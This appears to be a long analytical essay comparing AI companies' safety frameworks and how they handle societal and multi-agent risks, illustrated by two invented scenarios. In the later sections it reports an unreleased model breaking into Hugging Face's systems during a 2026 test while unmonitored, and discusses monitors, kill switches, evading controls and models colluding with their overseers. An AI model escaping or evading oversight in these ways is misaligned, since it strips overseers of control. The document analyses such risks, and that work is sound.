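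Case A falls short of OpenAI's severity threshold because nobody dies during the handover and the economy does well. Citizens may have lost the ability to govern themselves, but the threshold covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage. The case would qualify if the systems failed and brought the country to a standstill. With a national output of $2 trillion a year, a little over five weeks without production would cost $200 billion. In Case B, eleven factories shut and hospitals in two regions ration treatment. The harm to patients is grave, but it does not reach thousands of deaths or serious injuries unless the shortage lasts or spreads.

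Case A probably counts as net new, since the software of 2021 could not draft a national budget or set a bank's lending policy cheaply enough to make the staff redundant. Case B is less clear because people have caused shortages by panic buying for centuries, and the agents made it happen faster. OpenAI's wording gives scale, cost and the type of actor as examples but does not mention speed. Since these are examples, one could argue that an industrial shortage within a single afternoon is a new kind of outcome.

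Case B easily meets the last criterion, because the harm reaches hospitals by evening. Case A is slow, so it can only qualify as irremediable. By the fifteenth year, the easy early remedy is no longer available. The country could still train new officials and bankers, but this might take a decade, and the competition that removed their predecessors would remain. Whether such a remedy is "feasible" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's wording refers to the outcome "once realized", which favours assessing Case A at the fifteenth year, when it might meet the criterion.

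Measurability is thus the only criterion that both cases currently fail. OpenAI would not track either case even if it lowered its bar for severity and deleted the requirement about speed and permanence.

OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement supports this reading. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. New capabilities and risks could then emerge faster than people could oversee them. OpenAI calls the possible consequences hard to predict, and the route from faster research to thousands of deaths is no more definite than in Case A. But OpenAI can measure the acceleration, largely among its own researchers, and it tracks the risk.

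A risk must also meet a condition before OpenAI applies its five criteria. OpenAI assesses frontier capabilities, so the risk must come from a capability that becomes dangerous as it grows. In Case A, the systems only have to be good enough and cheaper than staff. A lending system that is twice as capable as an adequate one is not obviously more dangerous to the country, and there is no natural place to put a threshold. The Research Categories do not solve this problem because they also consist of things a model can do or tends to do.

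OpenAI also considers separate safeguards for harm from a malicious user and harm from a misaligned model, which it calls "two of the main ways" harm can come about. The phrase leaves room for other ways, but OpenAI lists no safeguards for them. Case B involves neither a malicious user nor a misaligned model, since all the customers are legitimate and all the agents obey them. One argument OpenAI suggests for showing that a model is safe is that it follows its instructions and that those instructions rule out routes to severe harm. The purchasing agents followed their instructions, but the instructions did not rule out a rush. An analyst who checked this argument for a whole industry's agents might have noticed the problem, but the framework calls for the analysis only where a tracked capability is involved.

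### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI's first framework, dated 18 December 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. The 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a published set of rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

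In the framework itself, OpenAI gave as a reason its belief that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which resembles one of Google DeepMind's arguments about structural risks. OpenAI said its own work at that level included sitting on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that maintains a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and supporting bills on the subject in Florida and California.

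OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each of the five criteria, but it did cite its definition of severe harm, and severity is the criterion persuasion most likely fails. If a model shifted the votes of a few hundred thousand people, nobody would die, and it would be hard to express the harm in money. Measurability is a less convincing reason for the exclusion. Researchers can measure how much a conversation with a model changes someone's opinion, although this does not come close to measuring the harm to a country's politics.

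The need for systemic solutions is not one of the five criteria, and it doesn't separate persuasion from the areas that OpenAI kept. For a model with Critical biological capabilities, the framework's table of responses includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. For a model with High cyber capabilities, it includes contributing to policies and tools for cyberdefence. OpenAI lists these societal measures next to its own security controls, and it could have listed its work on media provenance the same way.

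### The dispute over speed and permanence

Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's explanation about persuasion unconvincing and also objected to the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. There is a good case against this requirement, since a harm that kills ten thousand people over ten years is no smaller than one that kills them in a day. A remedy can also remain feasible for a long time without anyone using it, as in the early years of Case A.

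The best defence of the criterion is that it separates harms by the kind of response they need. Frameworks rely on blunt and expensive measures, such as withholding a model from everyone or stopping its development, and companies take these measures on the basis of forecasts. This makes sense when there will be no second chance. If a harm builds slowly and people can reverse it, the company will usually learn more by releasing the model to a limited group, watching what happens and correcting it. OpenAI drew this lesson from its long-running model, whose failures appeared in use and led to better safeguards. The criterion also covers slow harms that nobody can undo, because a risk needs to be either instantaneous or irremediable, not both.

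That defence works for harms a company can see. A developer watching Case A would see satisfied customers, growing use and hardly any complaints, and monitoring built to catch weapons requests or deception would not raise an alert. OpenAI could strengthen its position by stating who is responsible for watching for slow harms and what finding would lead the company to act, as it does for weapons through its thresholds.

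### What other frameworks cover

METR notes that each company's policy reflects its own approach to managing risk. The frameworks differ considerably in structure, but much less in whether they consider interacting AI systems.

| Framework | Risks covered | What the company evaluates | Interacting AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Each new or updated model or agent that might reach a threshold | Only a model colluding with the models that oversee it, as a research topic |
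| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | A model, judged by the catastrophic outcomes it could enable | Not among its threat models |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first version (2023) | Catastrophic misuse, autonomous capabilities | One model at a time | No category |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3 (2026) | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Individual models, and several together in periodic reports | No category |
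| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation, misalignment | A model, against set capability levels | No category |

Meta and OpenAI set a similar boundary for similar reasons. Meta starts from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and asks whether a model would make them possible, so its framework could cover Case B only if Meta had already identified a cascade among purchasing agents as one of those outcomes.

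Anthropic has changed its approach the most. In 2023 it assigned each model a safety level, based on laboratory biosafety levels, and attached safeguards to each level. Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, it has published reports that assess the risk from several of its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that the risk from misalignment is under control because the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and the company's precautions would probably mitigate much of the remaining danger. Anthropic assesses internal use separately from customer use.

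Reports of this type can address multi-agent risk better than a test of one model can, because they already cover several systems and the settings in which people use them. If copies of Anthropic's own models worked together against the company, the argument about misalignment would have to cover that. Case B would still fall outside it, because none of its agents is misaligned and many belong to other developers' customers.

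The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. All the frameworks compared here now cover biological and chemical weapons, where a company can learn much of what it needs to know by testing one model.

### What the law added to OpenAI's list

Legal requirements have widened the range of risks that OpenAI documents. To comply with California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, OpenAI keeps a *Frontier Governance Framework* with much looser entry criteria than its *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than that of the *Preparedness Framework*,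 and it doesn't require the risk to be net new, or to be instantaneous or irremediable.

The legal framework covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The *Preparedness Framework* also covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on its research list. Harmful manipulation includes much of what OpenAI stopped covering when it dropped persuasion. Loss of control includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and behaviour by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

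OpenAI has developed some of the four areas further than others. It divides cyber and weapons capabilities into three tiers with fairly concrete descriptions. It also has tiers for loss of control, based on how autonomous and deceptive a model is, but calls them exploratory except for those about AI self-improvement. It has set no tiers for harmful manipulation and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. It thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. So the document can now include a risk that is hard to measure, but it gives the company much less to do about that risk.

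Case B comes closer to qualifying here than under the *Preparedness Framework*. An afternoon's cascade could reasonably count as a single incident, its losses might exceed $1 billion, and all three developers' models would have contributed. But the case involves no cyberattack, weapon or manipulation, and every agent would have stopped if its owner had told it to, so it falls outside all four areas.

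Case A has no single incident, but whether it involves loss of control is a harder question. Loss of control depends on whether people can still direct a model or shut it down. The ministers in Case A can technically switch their systems off, but in practice they cannot, because the country would come to a standstill. A generous reader could call this loss of control. OpenAI's tiers suggest otherwise, because they measure expert-level autonomy, skill at deception and unauthorised action, while the ministries' systems are honest and follow instructions.

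Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal purposes. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin argues that this document is weaker than the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. OpenAI's legal framework covers some internal use, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight.

### Revisions after the summer of 2026

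During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* and that it needed a broader approach than the current version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

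Constantin also reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rules that tie safeguards to measured capabilities generally have this weakness, because a safeguard never takes effect if the estimate is too low.

OpenAI described changes to monitoring, alignment and security. Detectors now inspect the internal activity of its more capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing power it monitors. It also expects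 AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. AI systems would then be both attackers and defenders, but OpenAI did not propose to assess the risks of their interaction separately.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it still referred readers to the 2025 version. It described stronger safeguards for Astra in the announcement itself. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new edition of the framework among the company's posts from 7 October to 9 November.

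OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections by stage. Researchers isolate models during training, test alignment and closely monitor behaviour when staff use the models, and protect against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that monitoring now covers most internal and external uses. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, added that OpenAI uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

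A fast switch of this kind would be valuable if one company's agents got out of control. It would be much less useful in Case B, even if OpenAI extended it from research to customers' agents. OpenAI could stop only the agents running on its own models, and it would have no reason to stop them until the shortage was well under way.

Four outside firms will also assess OpenAI's models, and their assignments are similar in scope, with each covering one developer's models and controls. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations,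 and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Anthropic's revisions also refined its treatment of risks it already covered. Its August report listed five changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Two altered the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the others concerned the dates the reports cover, redactions and the review process. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company met a goal it had set for January 2027 by building an automated system that finds ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons, and comparing it with the work of outsiders it pays to find such gaps.

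In these announcements, neither company made harm from interacting AI systems a category with its own threat model, test or threshold. Competition between developers, another structural risk, got more attention. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. As Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he also proposed legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. The last matters because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. None of the principles covers how different companies' AI agents behave towards each other.

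## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's general safety statements treat societal and multi-agent risks

OpenAI and Anthropic discuss interacting AI systems, and the upheaval AI might bring to jobs and institutions, in essays, web pages and policy papers, but leave these risks out of their safety frameworks. In effect, they hold that a developer should name such risks and work on them, but outside the rules that bind its own releases. They have hardly argued for this position directly, so readers have to infer it from the terms they use for the risks, the reasons they give and the people they make responsible.

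### OpenAI's wording from 2023 to 2025

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI warned that AGI would come with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Its main remedy for disruption was to gradually release more capable systems, which it argued would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also wanted the world's institutions to agree on very wide limits to the use of AI, and thought they would first need more capacity and experience. It did not name a team of its own to do this work.

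OpenAI described several measures to address competition. Its charter had a clause about helping other organisations with safety, instead of racing them, in the late stages of AGI development. It capped its shareholders' returns so that it would have less reason to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. It also thought that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments, even if the technical work did not require it, because society might need the time. It said it would significantly change its plans for releases if they began to speed up an unsafe race. These measures were aimed at incentives and at relations between companies, although OpenAI did not use the word "structural".

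Five months later, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that managing the risks of superintelligence would require new institutions for governance and a way to make systems much smarter than people follow human intent. It formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work only on the second, which it called "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and put nobody in charge of the new institutions. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far and set a deadline of four years. Existing efforts elsewhere in the company continued to work on economic disruption, disinformation and over-reliance, and OpenAI was consulting experts from other disciplines on what it called sociotechnical problems.

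OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, before its deadline. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, claims that the team had received only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power, on ageing hardware, and that the Mission Alignment team that replaced it lasted 16 months. These figures need some caution because the article is an opinion piece by a severe critic. OpenAI had publicly attached a number and a date to the dissolved team's work, but it never attached either to its work on economic disruption.

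*How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 web page that OpenAI called a snapshot of its thinking, sorts the failures the company expects into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Disruption covers the "unpredictable and possibly negative effects" of rapid change, such as social tension, inequality and shifts in a society's dominant values. It also covers the risk that authoritarian countries use AGI better than democracies do and pull ahead. OpenAI says it treats this category differently because some disruption is inseparable from progress and some may be unavoidable. It concludes that societies have to find ways of "democratically deciding about these trade-offs", and that many solutions will need coordination and shared responsibility.

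OpenAI's categories are broader than Google DeepMind's. Misuse includes censorship and surveillance, so a dictatorship that entrenches itself with AI surveillance, one of Google DeepMind's structural examples, would count as misuse here. Misalignment includes actions on a user's behalf that have unintended bad consequences, which covers much of what Google DeepMind calls mistakes. Case B, in which forty manufacturers' purchasing agents cause a shortage in an afternoon, could arguably count as misalignment, since none of the agents' owners wanted that result. Case A, in which a country hands its decisions to obedient systems over fifteen years, could only be societal disruption, and it fits that category loosely because OpenAI's examples all concern which people gain or lose, or what people come to value.

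The page is mostly about methods, and the categories receive very different amounts of them.

| Category | Methods OpenAI describes | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests of dangerous capabilities, outside testers who try to break the safeguards, monitoring after release, information security, restricting a risky model to trusted users | OpenAI |
| Misaligned AI | Training on written policies and on human values, AI assistance for human supervisors, spending more computing power on reliability, containment and fail-safes | OpenAI |
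| Societal disruption | Gradual release so that society can adapt, public input on how models behave, policy proposals | "Societies", with OpenAI contributing |

OpenAI writes on the same page that it builds its evaluations from measurement goals because quantifying a risk helps set research priorities. It proposes no measure of disruption, so it has no stated way to tell whether society is adapting between releases. The 2025 text has no counterpart to the 2023 passages on racing, slowing down and the cap on returns, and OpenAI does not explain why. The steps that remain under shared responsibility are useful but milder, such as publishing research, funding other people's work, supporting government institutes and proposing "common sense rules of the road".

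OpenAI's statement discusses interacting AI systems only in a passage about control. It expects AI to run on personal devices and embedded hardware and to form "networks of interacting agents", which might copy themselves, collaborate or change their objectives. OpenAI says people must still be able to intervene and deactivate capabilities, and suggests remote monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes. It doesn't say which people should have this power, which is easy to decide when all the agents belong to one company. In Case B, each manufacturer could switch off its own agent, but nobody had authority over all forty.

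### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI wrote about societal disruption at much greater length in its April 2026 paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) quotes the paper's list of risks, which includes disruption of whole industries, governments using AI in ways that undermine democratic values, and concentration of power and wealth. OpenAI admitted that the gains might collect in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". It also warned that advanced AI could strain the institutions and norms that keep societies stable. It published the paper out of concern that institutions and safety nets could fall behind if policy did not keep pace with the technology.

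OpenAI says its policy and research teams developed *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* together. Eleven of the ideas concern the economy, including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, and taxes that fall more on capital as income from work shrinks. The other nine concern resilience, including audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting incidents to the authorities, legal limits on governments' use of AI, and an international network of AI institutes.

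OpenAI suggests that support such as cash payments, retraining and wage insurance should expand automatically when disruption from AI passes a defined threshold. This is an if-then rule with a measured trigger, like those OpenAI uses for biological weapons, except that it measures the labour market and the government has to act. Such a rule would probably not catch Case A, where officials and directors have stopped making decisions, but it makes it harder to argue that slow social harms cannot have thresholds. The paper does not commit OpenAI to changing its releases when the threshold is passed.

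None of the 20 headings covers harm between agents with different owners. Incident reporting might alert the authorities to a shortage like Case B afterwards, and limits on government use might stop a finance ministry from handing over its budget, but neither would do much about the banks.

OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory" and proposed choosing among them through the democratic process. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, had closed its inbox and was choosing researchers to fund. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) described critics who saw the 13-page paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism", a wish for hardly any regulation.

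Salvaggio makes the most specific version of that charge. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required third-party audits, incident reports and safety protocols for the most capable models, and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. The 2026 paper recommends audits and incident reports. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details or to a single state regulating the field. He also points out that OpenAI could carry out some of its proposals without government. For example, OpenAI asks for structured public input so that engineers and executives do not define alignment behind closed doors, and it could set that up itself "tomorrow". Whatever its motives, it could also start improving its own corporate governance, although creating a wealth fund would require a legislature.

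### Anthropic's two sources of risk

Anthropic separated technical and societal risk from the start. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave two reasons to expect danger. The first was the technical alignment problem, in which people may build systems that are more competent than they are and have goals that conflict with theirs. The second was that rapid progress would disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power within and between nations. Anthropic thought this could be catastrophic in its own right, and it expected the two dangers to compound, since competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

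Anthropic's plan makes structural risks a priority in only one of its three scenarios, which differ in how hard alignment turns out to be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic "may also pivot" to helping policymakers with structural risks, which would then be among the largest remaining. In the intermediate scenario, it concentrates on finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading those methods. In the pessimistic scenario, it gathers evidence that alignment cannot succeed and raises the alarm.

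The plan is a sensible way to allocate scarce researchers, but it fits badly with Anthropic's own account of the danger. If races push developers to deploy untrustworthy systems, competition matters most when alignment is hard, because a rushed developer can then do the most damage. Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that it should keep acting as if it might be in a bad scenario unless it has sufficient evidence otherwise. A company that follows this advice may never feel confident enough to pivot.

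Anthropic was already working on some societal questions. The last of the six research areas in its essay, "Societal impacts and evaluations", covered predicting how people would use its models, studying their economic effects and informing policy. The essay discusses interacting AI systems only as tools, such as two models debating so that a person can judge the answer more easily.

Matuschak, in a note titled *Anthropic*, found the essay unpersuasive because it does not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom he expects to gain from going faster. He also asked why other developers would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic partly addresses these concerns by acknowledging that research on frontier models could speed up dangerous deployments and by announcing plans for public commitments and outside evaluation. But it treats races mainly as an external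 hazard and says little about the pressure they would put on Anthropic itself.

### Multi-agent alignment under "Miscellaneous"

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives a rough count, by topic, of the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Multi-agent safety accounted for 0 per cent of them. Google DeepMind in particular had published on multi-agent interaction, but the survey found no paper specifically about making it safe.

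In January 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team asked its members which open problems they considered important and published the answers as *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. The list puts multi-agent alignment under "Miscellaneous", alongside methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge, because, the team explained, neither topic fit its other headings. The team described the list as a tasting menu for outside researchers and said that it lacked the capacity to pursue many of the items itself.

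The entry is short, but its central claim is the one that most developers' tests pass over. Transformative AI will probably arrive as many interacting instances, and these can fail together "even if each individual instance is aligned to human values". The copy of *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* on the forum mirror GreaterWrong spells out four ways this could happen:

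- Each instance causes a small harm that it dismisses as negligible, and the harms add up.
- One instance reports a critical problem to another, which passes it on, and the report never reaches anyone who can fix it.
- Several instances notice a problem and none responds, because it is unclear whose job it is.
- Instances that hold important information do not share it with those that need it, because they do not know about the problem.

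Anthropic notes that these failures are familiar in human organisations and suggests similar remedies, such as restricting what an agent may do in a given context or rewarding it for considerate behaviour. It calls the approach "learned governance" because the rules could be learned by observing the agents and could then adapt to new kinds of failure.

Three of the four examples resemble poor communication in an office where everybody wants the same result, and a single owner could fix them. Only the fourth, small harms that add up, resembles Case B, in which forty orders that each looked reasonable together emptied the market. Governing those agents would require authority over forty competing firms and three model developers, and Anthropic's entry does not discuss who might have it. The entry also does not mention agents that collude against the public, though elsewhere in the list the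 team worries that a model might collude with the system monitoring it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists more than fifty items from February 2025 to July 2026. Going by their summaries, one of them treats a group of agents as the source of the problem. Published in April 2026, it found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. The agents in each team presumably had the same owner.

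The broadest statement came from the Frontier Red Team, which probes Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 it published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* together with some experiments. The team called an increase in real-world interactions between agents "imminent" and expected agents to take over some institutions completely where they are faster or cheaper than people. It argued that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. The paper comes close to describing both invented cases, though the team said it was very uncertain what such interactions would look like at scale. Anthropic now had people working on the subject but still had no rule requiring it to act on their findings.

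### The case for keeping these risks outside binding rules

A binding rule needs a test and someone entitled to apply it. If OpenAI put "shifts in dominant values" into its *Preparedness Framework*, its staff would have to decide which changes in a society's values are bad enough to stop a product. Most people, including many who want the company to worry about the subject, would not want it to make that judgement. In a general statement, OpenAI can say that the danger exists and leave the judgement to voters. OpenAI says on its 2025 page that it mitigates each risk according to its impact and "how much we can affect it today", and it can do little alone about, for example, a country's tax system.

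With looser documents, a company can also take up a subject before it understands it. Anthropic's work on interacting agents went from an entry under "Miscellaneous" to a set of experiments in 19 months, without a framework having to change first. A low count in one year does not show that developers will keep neglecting a topic. The 2024 survey also found that 0 per cent of papers were on controlling untrusted AI systems, the study of safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned. Four months later, Anthropic gave that subject a main heading in its list, and it is now part of Google DeepMind's agenda.

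The weakness of the arrangement is that the company faces no consequences for neglecting these risks. Nobody could show that OpenAI did too little about societal disruption in 2025, because it had not said how much would be enough. A developer could partly fix this without a binding threshold, for example by committing to a date for publishing its findings. Anthropic's 2025 list is better than OpenAI's page in one respect, because Anthropic admitted that it lacked capacity and so told outside researchers and funders that the work still needed doing.

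### Objections to OpenAI's 2025 statement

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz mostly praises OpenAI's document and asks other developers to publish something similar, but he objects to its assumptions. He thinks OpenAI takes for granted that AI will remain a "mere tool" that people direct, and that the economy will stay normal, with savings keeping their value and people keeping their basic rights and access to what they need to live.

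He argues that the three categories cover every risk only in principle. One can read them as a person doing harm on purpose, an AI doing harm nobody intended, and things going badly although nobody did anything directly bad. The third would cover almost everything left over, but OpenAI's examples narrow it to a contest among humans that the wrong regime or social group might win. They leave out the possibility that people in general lose control of events. He wants a fourth category, or at least more emphasis, for the case where local incentives favour handing decisions to AI, one after another, until people have lost control. This could happen without misuse or misalignment, and it closely matches Case A.

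OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree about whether a developer can design human control. OpenAI makes it a core principle and describes tools for it. Mowshowitz replies that customers will remove the human from the loop as soon as the human stops contributing, and that those who don't will lose out to competitors. If he is right, OpenAI's control methods would work perfectly in Case A without changing the outcome, because the ministers could always have overruled their systems and chose not to.

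OpenAI can point to its own text in partial defence. It introduced the categories as failures it could see "from today's AI systems", listed the undermining of human control under misalignment, and acknowledged that any of the three could lead to an irrecoverable loss of human thriving. Mowshowitz noticed the reference to today's systems but thought the descriptions were plainly meant to cover AGI as well. The 2026 policy paper partly addresses his criticism with its warnings about concentrated power, AI beyond meaningful oversight and strain on institutions, but it still doesn't describe people willingly giving up control because each step benefits them.

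The other main critique comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* is part of a series in which individual authors speak for themselves. The response criticizes OpenAI's claim that AI progress is "continuous" and that releasing models step by step is therefore a safe way to learn, but it does not object to the societal disruption category. OpenAI also expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, until the world differs more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. The author calls holding both positions "doublespeak", arguing that change that large in so short a time cannot be gradual in any reassuring sense.

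This objection weakens OpenAI's treatment of disruption more than its treatment of misuse. Engineers can learn a good deal from each model even if a new one arrives every few months, but legislatures and schools can't adapt that fast, and time to adapt is the main thing OpenAI offers them. The problem remains even if "continuous" means only that there will be many systems instead of one decisive moment, because those systems could still arrive very quickly. OpenAI was franker about this in 2023, when it predicted that even a transition that began slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages and mentioned slowing down as a possible response.

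The MIRI author also accuses OpenAI of treating scientific uncertainty as permission to proceed, and compares this with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement on climate change. The author argues that a company that says it is building something smarter than humanity, and that it might not be able to control it, should have to show that the result will not kill everyone. In the author's view, OpenAI relies instead on an unproven hope that more capable AI will help solve alignment. OpenAI does call this hope "not yet proven" and says that new evidence could change its approach, but it continues building in the meantime.

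The case for requiring proof of safety in advance is much stronger for extinction than for disruption. No inventor could prove beforehand that a technology will leave employment and social norms unchanged, and a society might reasonably accept considerable disruption in return for the benefits. Even so, in 2023 OpenAI listed social and economic disruption among the harms that might one day outweigh the benefits of continuous deployment.

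## The case for bringing these risks into developers' technical agendas

Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its agenda partly because it expected people to have time to respond to them. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss such risks mostly in documents that do not restrict their releases. Since 2020, several groups of researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, have argued that AI developers should do at least part of the work on these risks. Some of their arguments suggest that a developer's existing safety work could fail without it, while others show only that someone should do it.

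### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to systems that they must be able to understand, instruct and control. They sorted cases by the number of parties, counting people first. In single/single delegation, one person (or an institution that acts as one) relies on one AI system. In multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many systems. They observed that most technical research on catastrophic risk dealt with single/single delegation. They agreed that it was the place to begin, since researchers who cannot align one system with one person are unlikely to manage anything more complicated. Their argument for going further runs as follows:

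1. Once someone can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will want to own it or share control of it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it.
2. Its owners will have a financial reason to sell copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it.
3. Many people and many AI systems will therefore soon be interacting, and a method designed for one of each does not take this into account.
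4. Society may therefore need solutions for many parties soon after it has solutions for one, so researchers should start on them beforehand.

Critch and Krueger also argued that progress on single systems can do harm. If a developer learns to make an assistant follow its owner reliably, it can sell the assistant to thousands of owners before anyone has studied what the assistants do to each other. Reliable control may also make a company in a race more willing to release its next model. Case B depends on this kind of reliability. Forty manufacturers had no reason to distrust purchasing agents that had worked well for months, and the agents turned a one-day plant closure into a medical shortage.

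Critch and Krueger acknowledge that an optimist could accept all this and still see no need for technical work in advance, because people with obedient AI systems could coordinate through treaties, laws and shared standards. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a counterexample, Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs sent share prices plunging. They do not predict which precedent will prove the better guide, but argue that preparing is wise either way, since pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcomes they fear.

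The two precedents moved at very different speeds, so they suggest different answers for the two invented cases. An agreement that takes 14 years might just arrive in time for Case A, in which a country's firms and ministries hand their decisions to obedient AI systems over 15 years. It would be useless in Case B, which takes place in an afternoon, unless someone had already built safeguards into the agents or the market.

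Critch extended the argument in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes patterns of interaction that continue regardless of which party plays which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

Competition between firms can work in the same way. In Critch's main story, companies adopt AI software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. They sell goods so cheaply that regulators struggle to show any harm to consumers, and they eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Two variants end the same way, one in which engineers lose their jobs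 before managers and one in which banks automate to keep up. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or company would not stop such a process, and that researchers would also need to reduce the competitive pressure or design ways for the parties to cooperate. He thought too few of the technical researchers who worried about human extinction were studying this.

A serious objection to the story is that if each company's AI system really served its owners, it would warn them of the coming disaster and work as hard to secure food and water as to build factories. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned towards productive business practices. That sounds like ordinary misalignment, which developers already study. Well-aligned systems might also negotiate an agreement that their owners could not reach by themselves.

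The objection is strong against the ending, human extinction, but weaker against the loss of control that comes before it. A company's directors might hear the warning and still tell the system to carry on without consulting them, because their competitors would not wait either. Case A requires only this situation, in which every system does as its owners asked and the owners all wish that everyone had slowed down.

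### Time to respond and the means to respond

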